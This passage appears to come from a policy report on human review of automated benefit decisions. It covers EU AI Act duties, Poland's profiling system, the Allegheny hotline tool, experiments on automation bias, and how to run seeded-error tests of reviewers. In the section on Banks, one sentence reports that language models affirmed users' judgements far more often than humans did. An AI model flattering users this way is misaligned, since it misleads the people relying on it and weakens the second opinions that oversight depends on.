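The memorandum does not reserve the final decision to an official, as the Canadian directive does at its upper levels. An agency could review the refusals, check a sample or rely mainly on appeals, and argue that its oversight was adequate. The words "principal basis" are also open to dispute, because an agency might claim that a score was only one of several things its officials considered. The Canadian directive would cover the score either way.

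The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while states run many American benefit programmes. In December 2024, New York's governor signed a law covering state agencies, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act. As signed, it prohibited them from using automated systems to deliver public assistance unless a law specifically authorised this and the system was subject to "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it and have the power to change its decisions. The definition referred to review and control of the decision-making process, so it did not clearly require anyone to read every file.

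The legislature amended the Act in early 2025, focusing on an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of the tools the state uses in hiring. The 2024 wording is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what a New York agency must do.

### Recording the choice under Article 27

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a public authority to record which of the five options it has chosen, though the Act does not prescribe any of them. Before first using a high-risk system, the authority must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The authority has this duty even if the developer has met all of its own obligations. For benefits systems, the duty starts in December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk duties.

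The assessment must describe the process in which the authority will use the system, how long and how often the authority will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how the authority will carry out human oversight in line with the developer's instructions, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The authority can reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. It must notify the regulator of the results and update the assessment when the facts change.

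An office could fill in the part on oversight with a sentence such as "trained staff supervise the system at all times", which would tell the regulator almost nothing. A useful entry for the benefits office would be closer to this:

- An official reads the full file for each of the 30,000 proposed refusals and for about 10,000 payments that are lower than the year before, with an average of 25 minutes per file.
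- Officials read a random 2,000 of the other approvals each year, and the office searches for similar cases when they find a fault.
- This takes 17,500 hours, or about 12 officials.
- Nobody reads the remaining 158,000 approvals unless the applicant asks.

Article 27 does not expressly require the last line, but the office should include it because it records, for the regulator and if necessary a court, which mistakes the office has accepted that its officials will not see. If four of the 12 officials leave and the office doesn't replace them, it has to revise the assessment, which no longer describes what happens.

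Article 27 is weaker than the Canadian directive in that the regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them, and no score requires the office to put a person at a particular point in the process. Like the developer's duties, Article 27 does not apply to software based entirely on written rules, although the staffing calculation would be the same.

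## Giving the reviewer time, information and authority

Even if an office budgets for 12 officials and 25 minutes per file, its reviews can still be poor, for example because the officials do not understand the software or because their manager dislikes overrides. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act covers part of this problem by requiring an authority that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The authority must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the authority has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the regulator.

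These duties, like the developer's under Article 14, start in December 2027 for benefits systems. Authority is the easiest requirement to check, while support is much vaguer. Support presumably includes enough time to read a file, but the Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload.

Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required developers and users of AI to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use these systems sensibly. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures that support AI literacy. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies. The benefits office could now probably comply with Article 4 by offering a general online course, even if staff learned little from it. Such a course would not satisfy Article 26, which requires reviewers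 to have the training they need to oversee this particular system.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Neither article explains when oversight is good enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably prevent harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power), they know about the danger and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to do so (fitting intentions). A person's oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions are met to a sufficient degree.

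EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) builds its practical advice on the same conditions. In the benefits office, they might translate as follows:

| Condition | Practical measure | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | An override that takes effect without a supervisor's approval | Reviewers can only accept or refer, or someone routinely reverses their overrides |
| Access to information | Wage records and letters next to the recommendation, and training on files the system got wrong | Reviewers cannot tell which months the software counted |
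| Freedom to act | Enough time, varied work, and a written rule that nobody suffers for a reasoned override | Reviewers privately disagree with refusals they have signed |
| Fitting intentions | Managers judge reviewers by whether their decisions are correct | Bonuses or rankings depend on the number of files closed |

For Sterz and colleagues, the third condition is that reviewers can choose a course of action and follow it through, which they cannot do if they are exhausted or if the work is so dull that their attention drifts. The EDPS puts more weight on fear, since reviewers may hesitate to override a system that could later turn out to be right. Longer breaks help with exhaustion and inattention but not with this fear.

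Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when the software is usually right. If one in a hundred recommended refusals wrongly rests on back pay, a reviewer who reads 18 files a day sees such a case about once a week. The software is right about income in all the other files, so checking it starts to feel like a waste of effort. Sterz and colleagues cite research on this "learned carelessness", which can develop even in conscientious people.

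An employer influences reviewers' intentions, which Article 26 does not mention, more than any training course does. In an EU experiment with 1,400 professionals, for example, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Sterz and colleagues also warn about role conflicts. If a team leader has to clear the backlog and also look out for wrong refusals, every careful review makes the backlog longer. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, designers cannot stop people with bad intentions, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

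The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, and nobody has shown that an office that meets them catches a particular share of errors. Sterz and colleagues deliberately use the vague words "sufficient" and "fitting" and leave open how much of each condition is enough. The list is more useful for finding out why a review fails, as the review in Poland did, than for predicting how many errors it will catch.

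### How Poland sorted its unemployed

In 2014, the Polish government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, explains that the country's nearly 350 job centres could not afford to help everyone. The first profile was for people likely to find work quickly. The second covered about two-thirds of the unemployed and received most of the help. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as disability or addiction. It covered about 30% of the unemployed, who in practice were offered little.

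The software used 24 items of information. Eight, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, were already on file. A job centre counsellor collected the other 16 in an interview, asking questions that sounded open and then choosing answers from a list. Each answer carried points, and the totals for "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness" determined the profile. People had written these scoring rules, so the AI Act, including Article 26, would probably not cover such a system today.

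Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the interviews in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The labour ministry advised counsellors to hide the lists from the unemployed so that nobody could give tactical answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so some counsellors recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others made sure the person was placed in the third profile regardless of the score.

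Counsellors could change the software's proposed profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to an early ministry count. Later figures were higher but stayed below 4%. At the early rate, reviewers in the benefits office would override 174 of 30,000 recommended refusals a year, fewer than the 300 that are based on the back-pay mistake alone.

It is unlikely that counsellors accepted the profiles mainly because the software was right, since in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless for their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. Counsellors also knew that they could intervene, since almost half of them had changed a profile at least once. Several things discouraged them from doing it more often:

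- **They had very little time.** In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less.
- **Overriding took more work than accepting.** A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, while one who accepted it did not.
- **They knew that the ministry could check.** The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes.
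- **Their managers often disliked overrides.** According to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them because they feared scrutiny from above.
- **The guidance pointed the wrong way.** The ministry's manual suggested a change when someone's attitude did not match their answers. It encouraged counsellors to catch people who were cheating, more than to correct mistakes that harmed them.

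The counsellors formally had the means to intervene, and they met each person face to face, but they mostly lacked the freedom to act. They also had incomplete information, because the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered it to disclose them in 2016.

The override rate also leaves out the counsellors' indirect influence. They entered most of the answers, so they could affect the profile without openly changing it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm often worked around it by adjusting answers. This may have helped some people, but an adjusted answer looks like any other in the records. The ministry could not learn from it that a question was badly designed, and the person concerned could not tell that a counsellor had used judgement. An authority that makes open overrides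 unpleasant is likely to see fewer of them because some staff will adjust answers instead, which makes its data less accurate.

Unemployed people had no separate right to appeal against their profile, so the counsellor's override was their most direct protection. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, partly because single mothers and disabled people were more likely to be assigned to the third profile.

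The Polish system ended for a different reason. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister regulate profiling. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main objection was that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use. The Tribunal found the lack of a separate appeal constitutional. It gave the government 12 months, and the minister's regulation would have lapsed on 15 June 2019, according to papers on the repeal from the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The act that abolished profiling took effect one day earlier. An authority could therefore fix this legal defect and keep every feature that discouraged overrides.

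Flaszyńska reports in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that profiling became a routine exercise and that job centre staff said the fixed list of help attached to each profile prevented them from acting effectively. Even with more time, a counsellor who chose the right profile might have had nothing suitable to offer.

People do not always defer to software like this. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied a risk tool that sometimes displayed the wrong score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they did not know about the fault, as long as they had other information that contradicted the score. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish case, likewise attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the mental shortcuts of individual officials.

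### Screens, reasons, quotas and explanations

Some of these influences are easy to change, such as when the reviewer sees the system's output. A reviewer who first reads "refuse" is more likely to notice facts that support a refusal, which psychologists call anchoring. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

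One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the system's result. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before deciding partly countered anchoring, although they liked the system less. Complaints from reviewers are therefore a weak argument against this design. A stronger one is that it works only where a person can reach a view unaided. An official can work out the cleaner's usual income from her wage records, but will struggle to estimate a fraud score from the same file. For such scores, the office could instead show the reviewer the evidence before the score and ask what, if anything, looks suspicious.

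An office could easily copy the Polish rule on justifications by accident, because asking for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the output looks like good record keeping. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who doubt they can explain an override well may avoid it, even when they believe the output is wrong. The office should therefore ask for the same thing whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the output, for example which document settled the matter. If this adds a minute to each of the 30,000 recommended refusals, it takes 500 hours a year, or a third of one official's working time. The office has to give applicants reasons for a refusal anyway, so some of this is work it already does.

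Quotas can undo the benefits of giving reviewers time, information and authority. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff formally had to review the debt notices that the system produced from tax data, but EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, influenced by targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, but those intentions came from management, and ethics training for junior staff would have done little to change them.

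Even a quota that looks reasonable can harm applicants. At 25 minutes per file, a reviewer in the benefits office can read 18 files in a working day. If the office turns that average into a daily target, a reviewer who needs an hour for the cleaner's file has to take the extra 35 minutes from other applicants. The office could instead use the average only to plan staffing, and judge reviewers by having a colleague reread a few of their files each month.

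The software's explanations are less reliable than they seem. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations that came with easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. But other research found that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, particularly when the task is difficult and people have an incentive to get it right.

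These findings are compatible if an explanation helps only when the reviewer can use it to check something. "Refused because February income exceeds the limit" is clear and true, and it would probably reassure a reviewer that the cleaner's refusal is correct. A row of figures for the past 12 months, with February highlighted as the month the software counted, explains the same recommendation but also shows that February was unusual. Developers should test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones, since an explanation that makes reviewers more confident in both has not improved their judgement.

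EDPS recommends that reviewers' training include examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that experiencing failures in training reduces automation bias. At the benefits office, an afternoon reviewing 20 closed files, including five the software got wrong, would probably prepare reviewers better than a lecture on bias. Reviewers should also learn whether to look harder for wrong refusals or wrong approvals.

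### Banks on the people around the system

These measures all concern a single reviewer working at a screen. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that this focus is too narrow and that the quality of oversight depends mainly on relationships between people. She draws on research into professions such as radiology, policing and law, which found that expertise develops through interaction with others and is not simply something an individual has. If so, an authority cannot train a reviewer once and expect the skill to last.

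Banks discusses three kinds of relationship. The first is between the professionals who use the system. A precise score or fluent text can seem certain, so officials may stop asking colleagues for a second opinion. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. The second is between users and developers. Developers need to study how people work together in the office as well as interview individual experts. The third is between users and the people their decisions affect.

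If Banks is right, the benefits office would spend some of its oversight budget on meetings. Its 12 reviewers could meet for an hour a week to discuss files on which they disagreed with the software or with each other. Over 45 weeks, this would take 540 hours, enough time to review almost 1,300 more files. That is a lot of review time to give up, but it would be worthwhile if the reviewers realised that several of them had seen odd refusals after back pay. A reviewer who sees one such case a week may put it down to bad luck, but 12 reviewers comparing notes would soon suspect the income rule.

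The office would also ask the company's designers to watch reviewers at work before building the screen and after each major update. Reviewers would need a named person at the company to answer their questions about suspected faults. They would be allowed to phone applicants. One call to the cleaner about the February payment could settle her case before anyone drafted a refusal.

Poland did almost the opposite, keeping its scoring rules secret and hiding the lists of answers. But short interviews and the extra work of overriding explain much of the result without Banks's theory, so the case does not prove it. The counsellors' working relationships also included local managers, who made oversight worse by discouraging overrides. Closer contact with applicants carries risks too. Dutch grants officials, for example, judged a student by his car.

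In her essay, she argues from research on other professions and does not test whether regular meetings help officials catch more wrong refusals. The figure on language models comes from systems that converse with users, so it may not apply to a risk score. Authorities could test the idea by introducing weekly case meetings in some teams but not others, then comparing how many wrong refusals each group approves. One office with 12 reviewers is too small for a reliable comparison, but a dozen offices that use the same software could run the test together.

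## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Comparing offices in this way requires a count of the wrong refusals that reviewers approve, which ordinary records do not contain. They usually contain only the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow. This is a poor substitute because it rises by the same amount whether an override corrects a wrong refusal or is itself a mistake.

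Suppose that 5% of the benefits office's 30,000 recommended refusals are wrong, which is 1,500 a year. The reviewers catch 40% of these, or 600. They also overturn 2% of the 28,500 correct refusals, so 570 people receive a benefit to which they are not entitled. These 1,170 overrides reduce the number of wrong outcomes by 30, from 1,500 to 1,470, of which the reviewers missed 900 and added 570.

A manager who saw only the 1,170 overrides, or 3.9% of all recommendations, might conclude that the reviewers were doing useful work. But very different reviewers could produce the same figure:

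| Reviewers | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals overturned | Overrides | Errors left, from 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1,140 | 30 | 1,170 | 390 |
| As in the example | 600 | 570 | 1,170 | 1,470 |
| Overriding at random | About 59 | About 1,111 | 1,170 | About 2,552 |

A low override rate is also hard to interpret. Police officers in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that estimated whether suspects would reoffend. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but the tool may simply have been right most of the time.

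### When review reduces errors

The example follows a general rule. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly override. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per recommendation and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

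In the benefits office, the left side is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, so the review corrects only slightly more errors than it introduces.

This condition is harder to meet when the software is more accurate. If the company improved its product so that only 1% of the recommended refusals were wrong, the same reviewers would catch 120 of the 300 errors but overturn 594 correct refusals, raising the number of errors from 300 to 774. If 10% were wrong, they would reduce errors from 3,000 to 2,340. An office should therefore repeat its calculation after a major software update, even if its reviewers have not changed.

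Real refusals can be wrong far more often than in this example. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect. That figure describes agencies' decisions, not the output of one program, but at a similar error rate even mediocre reviewers would do a lot of good.

The rule also treats all errors alike, which few people would accept. The 600 catches prevent wrongful refusals, which can make people like the cleaner lose their homes, while the 570 false overrides are wrongful grants, which mainly cost the public money. If the office counts one wrongful refusal as heavily as three wrongful grants, review reduces the harm from 4,500 units to 3,270, so it is worth having even though it looked almost useless before. This weight multiplies the left side of the formula. With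 a weight of three, the reviewers would need to catch only about 13% of the errors to break even, compared with 38% when both kinds count equally.

An experiment cannot determine the weight, so the authority should choose it before seeing any results and write down its reasons. If it chose afterwards, it could pick whichever weight made its review look good.

### How to run a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, an office mixes outputs it knows are wrong into its reviewers' caseload and counts how many they catch. The benefits office could run one as follows.

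1. **Collect files with a known right answer.** Closed cases are the best source, including those that the office corrected after an objection. Two experienced officials should decide each file independently, without seeing the software's output. They have to apply the law and not the office manual, or a manual that defines income as last month's pay will make the cleaner's refusal look correct.
2. **Choose the errors.** They should be of the kinds that the software really makes, such as counting back pay as regular income. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A test that consists only of wrong refusals covers errors of commission. To cover the other kind, the office can plant approvals in which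 the payment is too low.
3. **Add correct files.** Without them, a reviewer who overrides everything gets a perfect score.
4. **Hide the files in the normal caseload.** Reviewers should see the same screen and have the same time as usual. They should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files belong to one.
5. **Keep the test away from real people.** The office changes the names in the closed files and blocks the letters and payments that would otherwise follow. It must not put a wrong recommendation on a live application and wait to see whether anyone notices.
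6. **Count the results by type of error,** and note how long reviewers took and which documents they opened.

The fourth step matters because people work differently when they know someone is watching. Magesh and colleagues ran a trial with unemployment officials in Colorado. Quality assessors compared questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent in the same cases. They preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The officials may have been more skilled than average or had less of a backlog, but they may also have taken more care because they were in a study.

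The planted errors should also be rare. In 50 working days, the office handles 6,000 recommended refusals, of which about 300 are wrong. If it adds 100 planted errors and 300 correct files, the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 5% to a little over 6%, so reviewers have little reason to become more suspicious. At 25 minutes per file, the 400 extra files take about 167 hours, or a ninth of one official's working year.

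If the reviewers catch 40 of the 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from roughly 30% to 50%. The margin is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted. Here that is 2 × √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about ten percentage points either way. The office would need to plant four times as many errors to halve the margin.

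The test cannot rank individual reviewers, because each of the 12 would see only about eight planted errors. Someone who caught three might have a true catch rate of 10% or 75%. A manager who used these results in appraisals would mostly be rewarding luck, and would give reviewers a reason to override anything that looked planted.

The test also measures false overrides poorly. If reviewers overturn 6 of the 300 correct files, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%, a range that includes the 2.1% at which review stops reducing errors in this office. Estimating false overrides from real cases takes less work. The office could draw 300 of its 1,170 overrides at random and have a second official decide each file afresh, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If about 49% of the overrides turn out to be wrong, the yearly total is probably between 500 and 640.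 Since every override either removes an error or adds one, these second decisions also show whether the review reduces errors at all. The office still needs the planted files to estimate how many wrong refusals go unnoticed, because those 900 refusals are scattered among 28,830 accepted recommendations.

In a seeded-error test, the office can plant only errors it already knows about. These may be easier to spot than the ones it has never found, in which case the measured catch rate is too high, and testing more files will not correct it. Using errors from the random sample of approvals as well as from objections helps a little, because the sample includes errors that applicants did not recognise.

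### Recruiters and lenders who overrode half the advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that measured whether human overseers stop a system from discriminating. It did not measure whether they notice factual mistakes, and the participants worked in recruitment and banking, not in public administration.

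The researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do a timed addition task and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs drawn from these people, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some professionals decided alone, and others had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Participants knew which kind they had, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

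The professionals followed both systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

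The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against them. With the fair AI, the gender preference disappeared but the nationality preference did not. So people who rejected nearly half of a system's clearest recommendations still passed on its bias. An authority that reported a 45% override rate would look very vigilant but could have the same problem.

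Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it, so the fair AI neither removed nor strengthened their biases. This does not fully support the paper's claim that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which a seeded-error test could provide.

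### Caseworkers with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) report the closest study to a seeded-error test in public benefits. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other programmes but do not decide who is eligible. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions on California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct travel costs for a medical appointment. Two former or serving auditors had checked the answers to each question.

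Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers made between 0 and 21 of the suggestions wrong. The unaided group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was right 96% to 100% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher, and even one that was right only 53% to 73% of the time raised scores by 8 points.

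Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some participants had received a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right, those who saw a correct suggestion got 73% right, and those who saw a wrong one got 18.5% right. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, although only four of the 35 questions counted as easy. The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with it about equally often whatever its quality.

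Caseworkers also rejected a lot of the chatbot's good advice. Once the chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time, they did worse than if they had copied its answers. With a perfect chatbot, they still got 35% of the hard questions wrong.

On the 35 questions, the caseworkers' catch rate was 18.5% and their false-override rate was 27%. By the rule used for the benefits office, their involvement would have reduced errors only if the chatbot had been wrong more than 59% of the time. That overstates the problem, because these questions were harder than the rest. But the direction is the same in the full results, and the real chatbot the study was modelled on was wrong about 15% of the time.

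Caseworkers using the chatbot did much better than caseworkers alone, but worse than a good chatbot alone. The first comparison matters to an organisation that is thinking of buying a chatbot. The benefits office already has its software and wants to know what a reviewer adds, so it should compare reviewed decisions with the software's own output.

The caseworkers were tested under difficult conditions. They had no case file, the researchers asked them not to look anything up, and they typically spent 37 seconds on a question. More than a third failed an attention check, though their scores did not differ significantly from the others'. An official with 25 minutes and a set of wage records should do better than these caseworkers did, but one with four minutes and a summary is in a position more like theirs.

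*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a related result from an experiment with an older language model, GPT-3.5. People who consulted the model were no more accurate than the model alone. Also showing them arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model's guess was wrong, but not overall. A screen that makes reviewers more critical can raise both the catch rate and the false-override rate. A developer who reports only that a new design helped reviewers find more errors leaves out its effect on the false-override rate.

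Magesh and colleagues' trial in Colorado is the only one of these recent experiments with officials who decide on benefits. Eight unemployment adjudicators drafted follow-up questions for applicants and employers, in some weeks with a language model's suggestions and in others without. Six quality assessors compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. They saw no clear difference in quality, and adjudicators using the model were an average of four seconds faster per draft, which could easily be chance. All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, so an authority that evaluated it only by surveying staff would have judged it a success.

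The trial was small, and it used a modest model that the state could run on its own secure computers, so a current system might help more. The adjudicators also did not have to approve or reject a recommended decision. The trial is useful here mainly for its method, because an authority can use the same kind of blind comparison whenever a decision has no single right answer.

### Older experiments on risk scores and predictions

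Researchers found similar patterns before language models came into use. In the experiments in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), members of the public predicted what criminal defendants would do after release. Participants who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. They also used the score unevenly, in ways that raised their risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

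In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random, as in the last row of the table above. The remaining 10% did better. Human review can therefore improve on the algorithm's decisions, but an average over all reviewers may hide the few who do so. To identify them, the benefits office would need to plant far more than eight errors per reviewer.

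Some research does not find that officials trust machines too much. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed the prediction to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an algorithm or a human expert, and a repeat of the experiment with 1,345 civil servants produced the same result. In an earlier round with members of the public, participants were more willing to accept a low prediction, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over Dutch childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

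This is good evidence that civil servants give no extra weight to advice for coming from a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes. If reviewers accept a wrong recommendation from software as readily as from a colleague, they have no special bias towards machines, but the cleaner still loses her benefit.

### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from staff at work on a child welfare hotline. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using it in August 2016. Hotline staff decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect, and the tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's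 approval not to investigate.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros for facts about a family's history, so staff had seen scores that differed from those the model should have produced. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers could recalculate the scores and compare what staff did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong. The fault worked much like an unplanned seeded-error test on real cases.

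Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The study found no significant effect on racial or economic disparities in these decisions. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites further studies in which child welfare workers knew the limits of such tools and overrode wrong outputs. Some workers adjusted the inputs instead, as Polish counsellors did.

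The Allegheny result deserves weight because it comes from trained staff making real decisions about children at risk, outside an experiment. But most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so staff rarely faced a large error. More importantly, a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the correct data. A correctly calculated score can also be misleading, for example because the model learned from biased cases, and the study cannot show whether staff resisted those scores too. Staff also did not necessarily make the right decision each time they departed from a faulty score. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, risk is only one of the things that staff have to consider.

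### Why reviewers catch some errors and not others

The most plausible explanation for the difference between Allegheny County and Los Angeles is that Allegheny's hotline staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, which sometimes contradicted a score based on missing data. The Los Angeles caseworkers could check the chatbot's answers only against their memory of the rules. Since the questions were hard and the chatbot was often right, deferring to it was not unreasonable.

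However, independent evidence is not always enough for reviewers to catch errors. The radiologists in the EDPS's example had the mammogram in front of them, and wrong suggestions still misled them. A mammogram needs interpretation, which a suggestion can influence. If the reviewer opens it, a wage record that shows five months' pay in February is harder to misread.

Expertise and a real stake in the outcome also seem to help. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no special knowledge of the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies that used experts this way. This is a reason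 not to apply results from online workers directly to officials. But officials with a daily quota are also under pressure to finish quickly, and the radiologists were experts doing their own job.

Researchers disagree about how the type of task affects people's trust in algorithms. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people tend to distrust algorithms when they predict the future, and to trust them too much when they diagnose something that is already true. But according to the *Survey*, most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions. An authority therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will be sceptical of a risk score, or that they will defer to one.

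The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. The hotline staff overrode wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor, so people will accept some inconvenience if they think a child's safety depends on it. They may be less willing to do so for a slightly doubtful refusal at the end of the day.

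Whether reviewers catch an error can also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Reviewers in a benefits office concerned mainly with fraud might instead accept a wrong refusal more readily than a wrong grant.

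None of these studies varied all the conditions for the same group of officials, so the explanations remain partly guesswork. The benefits office can test the most important explanation on its own staff by planting two kinds of error. Fifty of the planted refusals could ignore back pay that is visible in the wage records, and 50 could rest on a mistaken risk score that nothing in the file contradicts. If reviewers catch 35 of the back-pay errors and 5 of the others, the overall catch rate is 40%, but the rates for the two kinds are 70% and 10%. An office that knew only the overall rate might give its reviewers more time for every file, but extra time helps little when the file contains nothing to check the score against.

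## Informing the person affected and handling a challenge

Some wrong refusals will get past even careful reviewers. In the benefits office whose reviewers caught 40% of the errors, 900 people a year would still be wrongly refused. Whether they get their money then depends on what the office tells them, who looks at their case again and what a court can find out about the software.

### Telling applicants that software is involved

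The cleaner should learn about the software before it affects her. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an authority that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. This applies whether the authority collects the data from them or, as with her wages, from another body. Article 15 lets her request the same information later.

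These duties are certain to apply only if no official really took part in the decision. French law goes further and requires authorities to tell people, on request, how far they relied on an algorithm, which criteria it used and how it weighted them, according to De Bellis's comparison of 11 legal systems in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*. French authorities must also mention the automated processing without being asked, according to Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require authorities across the EU to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in a decision about them.

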